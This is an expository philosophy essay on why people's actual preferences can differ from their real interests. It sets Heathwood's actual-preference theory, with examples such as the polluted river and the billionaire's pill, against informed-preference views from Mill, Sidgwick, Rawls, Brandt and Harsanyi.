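# Why a Person's Actual Preferences Can Differ From Their Real Interests

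## What preferences and interests are, and three ways they come apart

A preference is an attitude that ranks one thing above another. A person's interests, which philosophers also call welfare or well-being, concern how well their life goes for them. People usually prefer what is in their interests, so asking them what they want is normally a good way to find out what would benefit them. But people sometimes sincerely want things that make their lives worse.

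In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles argues against Socrates that people should let their desires grow as large as they can and then satisfy them all. The idea that a good life consists in getting what one wants drew little attention for most of the centuries that followed. Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* dates its rise to the early and middle twentieth century, when it gained its strongest following among economists. Governments now rely on a version of it when they use cost-benefit analysis. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson 2009) describes this method as measuring welfare by the satisfaction of preferences and inferring those preferences from what people would pay. Doctors and judges also face the question of whether a person's preferences match her interests when a patient refuses a treatment that would save her life.

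### Preferences, choices and reasons for wanting

*Preferences* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) defines a preference as a comparative evaluation that belongs to somebody. "Maria prefers the coast to the mountains" describes how Maria ranks the two, not which is really better or what either is like. A desire is a simpler attitude, a wish that something be so, and it involves no comparison. Philosophers state many theories of welfare in terms of desires, but this usually makes little difference, since someone who wants one thing more strongly than another also prefers it.

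A choice differs in kind from a preference because it is something a person does. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices and dropping all talk of mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, but many still infer preferences from what people buy, and this inference can be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would happily have taken it if there had also been an orange. Someone who judged only by her behaviour would conclude that she prefers no fruit to an apple in the first case and an apple to no fruit in the second, though her taste in fruit may not have changed. People also have preferences they can never act on, such as a preference for winning one lottery prize over another. The philosopher Daniel Hausman considers it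 a mistake to define preferences in terms of choices.

The distinction between choice and preference matters here because a bad choice need not come from a bad preference. If a man's finger slips at a vending machine, he may get crisps when he preferred chocolate. The puzzle about interests concerns people who get exactly what they prefer and are worse off for it.

People want some things for their own sake (final preferences) and others only as a means to something else (instrumental preferences). Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a ski trip coming up. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good. This suggests that only final preferences matter to welfare. Nearly everyone who holds a preference theory accepts this restriction, but Heathwood has some doubts about it. A father may want to see top marks on his son's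 report card only as a means to something else, yet seeing them still seems good for the father.

### What it is for something to be good for a person

Welfare includes health and more, but it is narrower than goodness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Similarly, giving money to charity may be morally good and good for the people who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

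A person can knowingly prefer what is worse for her, as when a parent gives up a career to nurse a sick child. Her preference differs from her interests, but this is less puzzling because she isn't trying to benefit herself. The difference is harder to explain when nobody would describe the person as making a sacrifice.

Something can be good or bad for a person in itself, or good or bad overall. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defines both by comparing lives. A thing is bad in itself if a life that contains it is worse than an otherwise identical life without it. It is bad overall if the life the person would lead if it happened, consequences included, is worse than the life she would lead if it did not. Twenty minutes of drilling at the dentist is bad in itself, because adding the pain and changing nothing else makes a life worse, but it is good overall because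 without it the person would have months of toothache.

This distinction concerns how something affects a person's life. It is easily confused with the distinction between final and instrumental preferences, which concerns why she wants it. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette for its own sake even though smoking is bad for him overall.

### The simplest preference theory

With these terms the simplest theory takes only a few lines. Heathwood states it in terms of desires; put in terms of preferences, it comes to this. Every satisfied final preference is good in itself for the person who holds it, and every frustrated one is bad in itself. How good or bad depends on how strong the preference is. A whole life is worth, to the person living it, the sum of all these amounts:

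welfare = (total strength of satisfied final preferences) − (total strength of frustrated final preferences)

Suppose a woman wants, for its own sake, to hear a particular concert, with a strength of 5 on some scale, and wants with a strength of 2 to stay dry. She hears the concert and gets soaked on the way home. The evening contributes 5 − 2 = 3 to her welfare. Had she stayed at home, dry and disappointed, it would have contributed 2 − 5 = −3. (Nobody has such a scale to hand, and the figures only show how the sum works.)

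A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about. On the standard version, the person need not feel satisfied or even know that it has happened. She must still want the thing when she gets it, but how long she has wanted it doesn't matter. Where a preference came from and how sensible it is also make no difference to the sum, and this will cause problems.

Much of the theory's appeal comes from its deference to what the person wants. The economist John Harsanyi called this principle "preference autonomy" and wrote that, in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The principle reflects a common view that it is hard to benefit someone by giving her things she does not care about and never will. The theory also allows for the variety of good lives without a separate explanation for each. On this theory, friendship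 and knowledge look like universal goods because almost everyone wants them. If someone truly did not want them, Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that they would do her no good as that they would.

A rival theory, hedonism, makes welfare a matter of pleasure and pain alone. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, such as those of writing a great novel, without her knowing that she was connected to it. Many people feel that it would be a mistake to plug in. A hedonist has trouble explaining why, but a preference theorist can easily explain it, because a person who wants to write a novel never writes one on the machine.

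Economists had a more practical motive for focusing on preferences. Pleasures are hard to measure and even harder to compare between people. Choices can be observed, and if they reveal preferences, an economist can use them to rank a person's options and put a money value on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the present dominance of desire theories to this convenience. Ease of measurement is a good reason for an economist to work with preferences, but it is little reason to believe that welfare consists in satisfying them.

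### Three cases

Suppose a hypnotist makes a man want to give his savings to a stranger. For an hour he wants this more than anything else, though he would have laughed at the idea the day before and will be horrified by it the day after. His preference seems defective because it is transient and conflicts with what he wants before and after.

A four-year-old with appendicitis refuses an operation because the anesthesia mask frightens her. A man with severe psychosis has steadily refused the treatment he needs, over several months, because his illness leaves him unable to weigh what the doctors tell him. In both cases the problem lies with who holds the preference, because neither patient has decision-making capacity, the set of abilities a person needs for a decision to count as theirs to make.

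A woman buys a used car because the dealer has told her it has done 30,000 miles, when it has actually done 130,000. Her preference for the car is ill-informed because it rests on a false belief. She is a competent adult and has wanted this car for weeks, so the problem is neither her capacity nor the timing of her choice.

People might discount the hypnotised man's wish because it is brief or because somebody else caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the wish is brief but nobody planted it. A boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head, wanting to pull the trigger to get back at her. He would plainly be better off putting the gun down. If a hypnotist's suggestion instead lasted for forty years, it would be much less obvious how to judge the wish.

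The car buyer presumably wants the car as a means of reliable travel, so her preference for it is instrumental and the simplest theory already does not count it. Her final preference is for whatever reliable travel will let her do, and the car frustrates it. But false beliefs and ignorance can affect final preferences too. Heathwood points out that someone may crave a slice of cherry pie for its own sake without knowing that he has become allergic to cherries.

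The cases also differ in how much evidence of a person's real preferences remains once we set the suspect one aside. We can look at what the hypnotised man wanted yesterday, and ask what the car buyer would have wanted had she known the mileage. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses interference that is at least somewhat connected to a person's own preferences and values and promotes his good as he defines it. This approach is hard to apply to children and some mentally impaired people, because we may be unable to discover their real preferences. Someone who develops psychosis as an adult may have left a record of what he cared about when well, but a four-year-old has no earlier adult preferences to consult.

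In all of these cases, what would be good for the person is a separate question from whether anyone may intervene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications, and someone could hold both that a competent adult is badly wrong about her own good and that nobody may interfere. Medical law is largely about who gets to decide, so a court that lets a patient refuse treatment has not found that refusing is good for her.

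### Constituting welfare and indicating it

Preferences might be connected to welfare in two ways. Satisfying them might be what welfare *is*, or they might only be a sign of it. If they are only a sign, they are still worth consulting, but satisfying them doesn't in itself make a person better off.

Economists have held both positions. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, which he measured indirectly by people's desires and the money they would pay to satisfy them. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists dropped the belief about consciousness and came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. They could keep much the same measurements while changing their claim about what was being measured. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, mentions a further position, on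 which "welfare" is a technical term for a person's preference ranking. Economists may define the word that way, but in that sense nobody could ever prefer what is worse for her, so the definition can't settle anything about the hypnotised man.

Whether preferences constitute welfare or merely indicate it makes little difference in ordinary cases. If Maria prefers the coast, both views give a reason to send her there. The views differ over cases like the hypnotised man who gives away his savings. Someone who thinks preferences constitute welfare must say either that giving away his savings is good for him in itself and the harm lies in what follows, or that only some preferences count and his is not among them. Someone who thinks preferences merely indicate welfare can say that hypnosis made his preference an unreliable indicator. That is easier to say, but it leaves more to explain, because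 anyone who calls the indicator unreliable must have some idea of what welfare is.

There are three main competing views of these cases. The actual-preference view holds that welfare consists in getting what one actually wants. Heathwood defends it by arguing that a harmful desire is harmful because satisfying it frustrates the person's other desires. The informed-preference view holds that welfare consists in getting what one would want with better information and fewer errors of reasoning. Fumagalli distinguishes this from an "ideal" version, which requires complete information and unlimited reasoning ability. Hausman and McPherson put forward the evidential view, which holds that when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. On this view, preferences do not themselves make anything good for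 a person.

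## The view that actual preferences already explain the gap

Many philosophers think harmful preferences are enough to refute the simplest theory. Robert Adams called them "the gravest disadvantage of the theory", and James Griffin found the objection "overwhelming". Heathwood cites both but argues that the unamended theory can explain why people want things that are bad for them, without appealing to what they would have wanted if they had known more.

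He sets out the objection as a short argument:

1. There are defective desires, meaning desires whose satisfaction does not make the person better off.
2. If the simplest theory is true, there are no defective desires.
3. Therefore the simplest theory is not true.

The argument works only if "defective" means the same thing in both premises, and Heathwood thinks no single meaning makes both true. The first premise seems plausible because examples are easy to find, and the second because the theory makes every satisfied final preference good in itself. If a defective desire is one whose satisfaction is bad overall, then such desires exist, but the theory allows for them. If it is one whose satisfaction fails to be good in itself, then the theory rules such desires out, but Heathwood denies that there are any.

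### The polluted river

His main example is a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river and does not know that it is polluted. Suppose the man wants to quench his thirst for its own sake, with a strength of 5. If he drinks, he will satisfy this preference and then fall ill, and the illness will frustrate other preferences with a total strength of 14. If he doesn't drink, he will stay thirsty for a while and nothing else will happen.

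| | Whole life | Life cut off before the illness |
|---|---|---|
| He drinks | 5 − 14 = −9 | 5 |
| He stays thirsty | −5 | −5 |

Over his whole life, the man does better by staying thirsty, since −5 is higher than −9. Drinking is bad for him because of what he will actually want once he is ill, such as to keep his food down and get some sleep. The calculation doesn't depend on what he would have wanted if he had known about the pollution.

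Whether drinking is a mistake also depends on how bad the illness is. Drinking moves the first part of the sum from −5 to 5, so it is a mistake only if the illness frustrates preferences worth more than 10. A very thirsty man beside a slightly dirty river may be better off drinking, as most people would think.

Heathwood tests whether the drink is bad in itself by imagining that both lives end a few minutes later, before any illness begins. He expects everyone to agree that the life in which the man quenches his thirst is better than the one in which his throat stays parched, and it is hard to see what in those few minutes would be bad for him if he drank. Heathwood treats the dentist the same way, arguing that someone who was going to die straight after his appointment, whether or not he went, would be better off skipping it.

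The harm need not consist of frustrated preferences. If the river killed the man instantly and painlessly, he would have no frustrations afterwards, but he would miss out on everything he would have wanted and got had he lived. Comparing whole lives also accounts for this loss.

Heathwood says the river case confirms the theory, which seems too strong. The case removes an objection to the theory but gives little reason to prefer it to its rivals. A hedonist would also say the drink is bad for the person, because being ill is unpleasant, and so would someone who counts health as an objective good.

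### Preferences between lives and preferences within them

This defence is odd. The theory was supposed to defer to people's preferences, yet it implies that the thirsty man is wrong to prefer drinking to not drinking.

Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, explains how this is possible by separating two kinds of theory. On the first, one life is better for a person than another if she prefers it as a whole. Heathwood calls the plainest version of this "Naive Preferentism" and rejects it because it implies that the man is better off in the life where he drinks and falls ill, and that nobody would do him a favour by warning him. On the second, his preference between the two lives doesn't count. The value of each life for him is instead the sum of how far he would get what he wants at each moment within it. The simplest theory is of this second kind, and the reply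 about the river is available only to theories of this kind.

Adding up preferences within a life also deals with a case that information alone cannot fix. Heathwood describes a man so frightened of dentists that he would rather put up with almost anything than visit one. He knows what will happen to his teeth and can imagine the toothache vividly, but he still prefers to stay at home. He is already fully informed, so an informed-preference view wrongly implies that staying at home is best for him. Adding up his preferences shows that he is better off going, since months of toothache will frustrate many more of them than an hour of drilling. Someone who favours informed preferences could reply that the man is reasoning badly, but he may be reasoning perfectly well and simply be scared.

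A drawback is that the theory gives people much less say over what is good for them than it first appeared to. Heathwood illustrates this with a case in which an eccentric billionaire offers you a new life. You would move to a city that does not appeal to you, live among people you have no wish to know, and take up a career that bores you. You could never go home or see your family again. But you would also get a pill that gradually made you want all of this and miss your old life less. Your present life is decent but has some frustrations, and the new one would satisfy far more of the preferences you would have while living it.

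Most people with friends and projects they care about would turn this down without much thought. The simplest theory implies that they would be turning down a better life, and Heathwood accepts this. He points out that hedonism and objective-list theories can have the same implication, because the new life could be full of pleasure or of anything else on the list. The case therefore gives no reason to switch to either. He also thinks someone can sensibly say that the new life would be better for her but that she prefers a worse one for the sake of what she cares about now. He finds it harder to accept that her refusal would be irrational. To avoid that conclusion, he suggests that a person's present desires may give her reasons to act that have nothing to do with her welfare.

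That reply is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, which was one of the theory's attractions. In the billionaire's case, the person's own preferences are clear, yet they are overridden by preferences that she does not have and does not want to acquire.

### Wishes that advertising creates

The simplest theory already requires a person to want a thing while she is getting it, a condition Heathwood calls concurrence. Someone who wants fame today, loses interest overnight and becomes famous tomorrow has not had a desire satisfied in the sense that matters to welfare. The benefit depends on how strongly she wants the thing while she has it, and on how long she both wants it and has it.

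Concurrence resolves an old complaint about desire. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared some of the things people want most to Dead Sea apples, which turn to ashes in the mouth. His solution was to count only what people would want if they knew in advance what getting it would be like. Heathwood reaches much the same result without imaginary knowledge, because on his view getting something does not add to a person's welfare if they no longer want it when they get it.

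He thinks wishes prompted by advertising are usually like this. His example is a man who watches infomercials late at night and comes to want a device that cuts hair with a vacuum cleaner. When it arrives, he will probably wonder why he wanted it. If so, the theory implies that getting it did not benefit him, and that he is worse off if he minds about the wasted money.

Suppose instead that the man is delighted with the device and stays delighted. Then the theory implies that it does him good, and Heathwood thinks this is correct. He does not believe that a desire is defective merely because it arose in a way we object to. In an intermediate case, the man likes the device but could not afford it. If his pleasure in owning it satisfies a preference of strength 3 and the lost money frustrates others with a total strength of 8, the purchase leaves him worse off by 5. The theory then implies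 that the purchase was bad for him for the same reason that the drink from the river was.

Some people will object that the man doesn't *really* want the device, because the wish belongs to the advertiser and not to his true self. Heathwood replies that the only way to make sense of an "inauthentic" desire is as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires. Satisfying such a desire may well frustrate the others, which would make satisfying it bad overall under the theory.

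This covers the ordinary cases, but it has two problems as a general account of authenticity. First, a wish that conflicts with a person's other wishes can still outweigh them if it is strong enough. If somebody plants a wish of strength 20 in a man, and it frustrates other wishes of his that add up to 12, the planted wish outweighs them. Second, a sufficiently thorough manipulator would change the other wishes as well, leaving no conflict. Heathwood could accept both results, since he does not think a desire's origin matters in itself. But this gives someone who was worried about where the wish came from no reason to stop worrying. The same worry applies to hypnosis, where the wish may disappear before anyone has to face it.

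### Whether the theory needs idealised preferences

If Heathwood is right about the river, the most common reason for replacing people's actual preferences with better-informed ones fails. Lin argues for a similar conclusion in his 2019 paper, *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize*, which he summarizes in *Philosopher Spotlight* (2021). Subjectivists hold that how well someone's life goes depends entirely on how far it satisfies her favourable attitudes, such as desires. Lin argues that they need not count only the attitudes she would have if she were fully informed, fully rational or otherwise improved.

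Lin's 2019 paper, as quoted in Fritts's *Well-Being and Moral Constraints*, defines subjectivism as the view that a thing is basically good for you if and only if, and because, it satisfies a favourable attitude that you have "under the right conditions". People who idealise preferences include full information and rationality in those conditions, but Lin thinks they can leave them out. The word "basically" excludes things that are good only as a means, such as a supermarket being open when you are hungry. Much ordinary ignorance is about such means. The thirsty man, for example, is right to want his thirst quenched but mistaken about the river.

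Subjectivists also have a positive reason to stay with actual preferences. Sobel notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that subjective accounts make a person's good depend on what she desires. If the desires that count are ones she would have only after much instruction, then her good may depend on desires she has never had and never will have.

People also find out what they like by trying things, which can be good for them even if their tastes later change. Someone who loved sweet wine at twenty benefited from drinking it then, even if she cannot stand it at forty. If we judged her interests by what she would want after full acquaintance with wine, we might have to deny that. Similarly, the early weeks of a friendship are good partly because the friends do not yet know each other well.

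Lin is not a subjectivist. He thinks nearly all existing versions of the theory have implausible implications about the welfare of newborn infants, and he leans towards an objective-list view. He still considers the question worth settling, because he expects the correct list to include something like getting what one desires or achieving one's goals. If it does, even people who reject preference theories have to decide whether a person's actual or idealised desires count.

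A defender of actual preferences could be stricter than Heathwood. A student might long to be a barrister but be quite mistaken about the work, which she would find so dull that she would give it up within a year. Because Heathwood's theory requires concurrence, it implies that a career at the bar would do her little good, since she would stop wanting it soon after she got it. A stricter defender could object that this gives almost no weight to something she cares about intensely. On the stricter view, the career is good for her now because she wants it now, and it will stop being good for her when she stops wanting it.

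On this version, her preference can still be criticised. It may clash with her other wants, or be so hard to fulfil that she would do better to want something else. It may also rest on a false picture of the work, which makes disappointment likely. None of these faults makes the career worthless to her today. Her parents would have a reason to arrange a week for her in a barrister's office, but they would have to weigh what she would lose by giving up her ambition against the chance of her finding one that lasts. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) defends subjectivism without idealising conditions for people whose wishes have adapted to oppression, and argues that such cases count against idealising.

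The student does benefit from her ambition while she has it, as the stricter view holds. But the benefit comes from looking forward to the career, and she would get it even if no barristers' chambers ever took her on. She enjoys looking forward to the career only because she wants it, but that does not show that the career itself would do her any good, so Heathwood's version seems more plausible on this point.

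### Options a person has never heard of

Under this theory, a preference is at fault only when satisfying it leaves the person's preferences less satisfied overall. In the cases so far, people were mistaken about something they wanted. But someone can also fail to want a thing because she does not know it exists, and then there is no mistaken preference to fault.

Actual preferences easily explain some of these cases. Suppose there is a clean spring behind the trees, a few minutes' walk from the river. The thirsty man has no preference for the spring because he has never heard of it, but he does want to quench his thirst. If the tired feet he would get from the walk count as −1, going there would be worth 5 − 1 = 4, compared with −5 for staying thirsty and −9 for drinking from the river. His ignorance is bad for him because drinking from the spring would satisfy a desire he already has.

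Suppose a woman would have loved playing the cello but grew up in a place where nobody had one. She has no preference for playing the cello that could be frustrated, so on the simplest theory her lack of a cello is not bad for her in itself. But we can still use the theory to compare her life with the one she would have led if someone had given her a cello when she was ten. If that life would have contained an extra 30 units of satisfied preferences and an extra 12 units of frustrated ones, mostly from practising, then she is 18 units worse off than she could have been.

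Heathwood treats undeveloped tastes similarly. He imagines that he likes background music and mashed potatoes, while his twin likes Mozart and fine cooking. The twin may be better off for two reasons. People tire of bland things sooner, and they may come to want things like Mozart and fine cooking more intensely and so get more from having them. Neither reason requires Mozart to be better in itself. Heathwood adds that someone who will never be able to afford concerts and restaurants may be better off keeping the cheaper tastes.

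So the theory can recognise that a contented person has missed something, and it can also explain why merely giving her the thing may not help. Griffin points out that giving him caviar now, before he has learned to like it, would do him no favour, even if he would want it after suitable training. Similarly, a cello would do the woman no good if it stayed in its case. Here the actual-preference view does better than a theory that simply gave people whatever their better-informed selves would want.

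The sum counts any preference a life would contain, whatever its source. The cello adds 18 because the woman would have come to want to play and would have played, and the billionaire's pill adds to the total in the same way. Most people would say that the cellist had discovered something that suited her, whereas the pill had given somebody a liking that did not suit them. The simplest theory cannot account for this difference. One could reply that the cellist's liking would have grown out of her own temperament, but then the theory would be relying on what she was disposed to want once she knew about the cello, which is already close to the informed-preference view.

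The same difficulty arises when a person's wants shrink. Suppose the river leaves the man placid rather than ill, with a few simple, easily met wants. If he satisfies these as often and as intensely as he would have satisfied the old ones, the theory implies that drinking did him no harm. Heathwood would probably say that the man's life had become worse in some other respect, such as dignity or excellence, without becoming worse for him. He says something similar about a man who wants only to count blades of grass. This reply is consistent, and it may be right about the grass-counter, who never wanted anything else. It is less convincing about the man at the river, who had other plans that morning and would have been horrified to learn what the water would do to them.

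### Heathwood's own reason for doubt

In the same paper, Heathwood says he thinks the simplest theory is "probably false", because people want things that have nothing to do with how their own lives go. In the best-known example, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. The simplest theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, at least if he still wants it when it happens, and that is hard to believe.

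Parfit suggests counting only preferences about one's own life, but it is hard to say which preferences those are. Mark Overvold proposed counting a desire only if the person must exist for it to be satisfied. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much. He imagines a philosopher who devotes his life to making his papers widely read and admired, succeeds, and enjoys all of it. People could read and admire the papers even if he no longer existed, so on Overvold's test his greatest success would not count towards his welfare.

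Heathwood's own solution is that Parfit gains nothing because he never finds out. In his dissertation, Heathwood replaces the simplest theory with one on which a person benefits whenever she wants something and at the same time believes that she has it. This is still a theory about actual preferences, and it also implies that drinking from the river is bad for the man, because he will know that he is ill and will not want to be. *The problems of defective desires, dead sea apples, and intrinsically quirky desires* keeps the kind of theory that Heathwood gave up, on which a person's well-being depends on whether her actual desires are in fact fulfilled, whatever they are about.

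On Heathwood's revised theory, a buyer who never discovers that the dealer lied to her, and has no trouble with the car, has lost nothing. Heathwood accepts such consequences, writing that "what you don't know can't hurt you". But accepting them means giving up the preference theorist's explanation of why people would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. A woman on the machine who wants to write a novel and believes she is writing one has everything the revised theory requires.

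## The view that informed preferences define a person's interests

Heathwood is in a minority in defending actual preferences. Most philosophers who connect welfare with preferences think that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew more. Sobel lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, James Griffin and Peter Railton among those who worked out or endorsed a version of this view, and he traces its root idea to John Stuart Mill. The versions differ a good deal, partly because later writers tried to correct errors in earlier ones.

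### Mill's judges and Sidgwick's forecast

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), argued that some pleasures are better than others in kind, not just in amount. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he proposed asking people who have experienced both. The more desirable pleasure is the one that all or almost all of them clearly prefer, provided they don't prefer it out of a sense of moral obligation. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought it "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and he discounted the fool's opinion because the fool has experienced only his own kind of life.

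Many people who know the higher pleasures still choose the lower ones. Mill thought that some of them choose the nearer pleasure out of weakness, knowing it is worth less, and that others have lost the ability to enjoy anything better because their work and company gave them no chance to exercise it. A competent judge must therefore still be able to enjoy both kinds of pleasure. This requirement is reasonable, since someone who has gone deaf is a poor judge of a concert, but it also lets Mill disqualify almost any experienced judge who disagrees with him.

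Later writers kept Mill's idea that a preference carries more weight when the person is acquainted with the options, but they dropped much of the rest of his view. Mill was a hedonist, and his judges are other people, who could outvote a woman about what suits her. In Sobel's statement of the root idea, the person herself is the judge and the options can be anything. One thing does more for her well-being than another if she would prefer it for its own sake when fully acquainted with both, moral considerations aside.

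In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick started from Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. He considered a man who wants champagne although he knows it will disagree with him. Sidgwick's explanation is that the man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so the thought of them does too little to weaken his desire. Sidgwick therefore defined a person's good as what he would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. Heathwood's dental patient, who pictures the toothache and stays at home anyway, may have the same problem, and might go to the dentist if he could feel next month's toothache as sharply as today's fear.

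Sidgwick added that we should ask how strongly the person would want the thing if he thought he could get it by his own efforts. Sensible people try not to long for perfect health or great wealth when these are out of reach. If they succeed, their desires weaken, but they don't conclude that health and wealth would do them less good.

Sidgwick then defined a person's good on the whole, with all consequences counted, as what that person would want *now* if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the results of every course open to them. He rejected the idea that a man has chosen well if he never regrets his choice, because some choices change what people want, and a man who has come to live like "a contented pig" will have no regrets.

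The word "now" in Sidgwick's definition helps with a case that is a problem for the simplest theory. If the river water left the thirsty man placid, with a few easily met wants, the simplest theory implied that drinking it might not harm him. Sidgwick's definition implies that it would harm him if, before drinking, he would have rejected the life ahead of him had he fully foreseen it. But the man's wishes on one morning then determine the value of decades in which he will no longer have them.

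Sidgwick called this definition "intelligible and admissible", and noted that it refers only to actual or hypothetical facts and involves no value judgement. But he did not adopt it in the end. He thought it closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he had only himself to consider. Later philosophers mostly kept the condition of a perfect forecast but dropped the requirement that desires be in harmony with reason.

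### Rawls's plans and Brandt's test

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applied the idea to whole lives. As Heathwood quotes him, a person's good depends on "the most rational long-term plan of life" for that person. This is the plan they would choose as the best way to realise their more fundamental desires if they reflected carefully, knowing the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry out each plan.

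Plans matter because several well-informed desires can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a woman wants to be a surgeon, raise five children and live in a remote valley, and would still want each of these however much she learned. We could not tell which life is best for her from a list of her informed desires. Rawls offers some principles of rational choice for comparing plans. She should use effective means to her ends. She should choose a plan that achieves everything another does and more, and if two plans have roughly the same aims, she should choose the one more likely to succeed. These principles rule out bad plans, but they don't determine how she should weigh being a surgeon against living in the valley. For that, Rawls relies on what she would decide after reflecting on what each life would be like.

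Rawls took a person's more fundamental desires largely as given, while Brandt examined the desires themselves. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, while nobody praises, threatens or persuades her. She doesn't have to be omniscient, because Brandt limited the facts to those available at the time, such as what the science of her day accepts.

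The repetition matters because people can know a fact without it much affecting what they want. A man who was bitten by a dog at five may still avoid dogs at forty, even though he agrees that most of them are harmless. Under Brandt's test, he would recall this every time he met a friendly dog, along with how little it resembled the one that bit him. Brandt would call his aversion irrational if it then faded, but rational if it stayed exactly as it was, however odd it looked to others. The test can therefore show that a preference is irrational even when it does not rest on a false belief, but it gives no grounds for criticising a preference that survives.

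### Harsanyi's true preferences

Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good for him, so it is hard to see how he could want something bad for him. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), Harsanyi answered that wanting something bad for oneself makes sense only if what the person is now trying to get conflicts with his own preferences at some deeper level. He distinguished the *manifest* preferences that people show in their behaviour from their *true* preferences, which are those they would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

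The requirement about state of mind covers cases that the requirements about information and reasoning don't. A man at an auction may know exactly what a horse is worth and have done his sums correctly, but bid twice that because he can't bear to lose to his brother-in-law. Only this third condition explains why his bid may not show what he truly prefers.

Harsanyi also excluded sadistic, envious and malicious preferences from the total that society ought to promote, even if they are somebody's true preferences. This is a moral restriction, and it leaves open whether a sadist benefits from getting what he wants.

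In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi later called true preferences "informed" and the actual preferences that conflict with them "mistaken". His first example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. Harsanyi says that Ron's informed preference is for A. This is correct, but it only weakly supports the theory, because Ron's preference, like the car buyer's, is merely instrumental, and even the simplest theory doesn't count instrumental preferences.

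Drug addiction is a better test, and Harsanyi discusses it. An addict may know that the drug is ruining his health and family life, but also know how much he enjoys it and how unpleasant withdrawal would be. Harsanyi thinks the only way to find out the addict's true interests is to find out his considered judgement. If he decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and shows that he is serious by seeking medical help, his informed preference is to give it up, even if he gives in whenever the craving comes. If he decides just as carefully to keep taking it, that is his informed preference.

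The same reasoning applies to painkillers for the dying. Most patients in severe pain would presumably want them, but Harsanyi repeats Griffin's story that Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. So two patients with the same disease and the same information could have opposite interests in the same drug. This difference is harder to allow for in a list of what is good for patients.

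Harsanyi also requires informed preferences to be genuine, a condition that has little to do with information. He thinks that if a person with a compulsive disorder wants to wash his hands dozens of times a day, that wish is not genuine, and neither is the taste of someone who has talked himself into liking whatever is fashionable. The hand-washer may know all about germs, so Harsanyi needs some other reason to discount his wish. He says it comes from an inner compulsion contrary to the man's true preferences. But he was supposed to define true preferences as those that would survive full information and careful reasoning, so he is relying on some further idea of which wishes belong to a person.

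Some economists think Harsanyi should have gone further. *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness* argues that the reasoning that took him from actual to informed preferences leads to the conclusion that happiness is what ultimately matters. Harsanyi would have resisted this because he thought people want real achievements and real love, not just the experience of seeming to have them. His theory therefore keeps the explanation of Nozick's experience machine that Heathwood's revised theory gave up.

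### Stating the view as a formula

Call the person A and her informed self A+, as Railton does. The view that has emerged so far comes to this:

X is good for A if and only if A+ would want X for herself.

The view depends on what A+ is like. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds up the description in stages. A+ must first know about X and its effects, because otherwise she might want a powerful drug without knowing what it does to people over the years. Many philosophers add that she must know about the alternatives, since a job can look attractive until one hears of a better one. She must also be able to understand all this. She may need experience as well as facts, since someone choosing between two films can read every review and still not know how either would affect her until she has seen it. Finally, she must be good at working out how to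 get what she wants.

This information has to be able to both remove preferences and add them, and Sobel gives an example of each. In the first, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. If she knew this, she would presumably stop wanting to marry. In the second, Sobel has no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, but he would love it if he did.

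Someone who wanted to change the simplest theory as little as possible might use information only as a filter, keeping A's actual wants and crossing out those that A+ does not share. Suppose that A wants the marriage and a cup of coffee, while A+ wants the coffee and some pineapple. The two theories then count different things as good for A:

filter: {marriage, coffee} ∩ {coffee, pineapple} = {coffee}

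full formula: {coffee, pineapple}

Both versions give the right answer about the marriage. But the filtering version can only remove preferences that A already has, so it implies that pineapple would do her no good until she started wanting it. Sobel points out that a parent who says "try it, you might like it" is giving a sensible reason, which depends on what the child would want after tasting the food.

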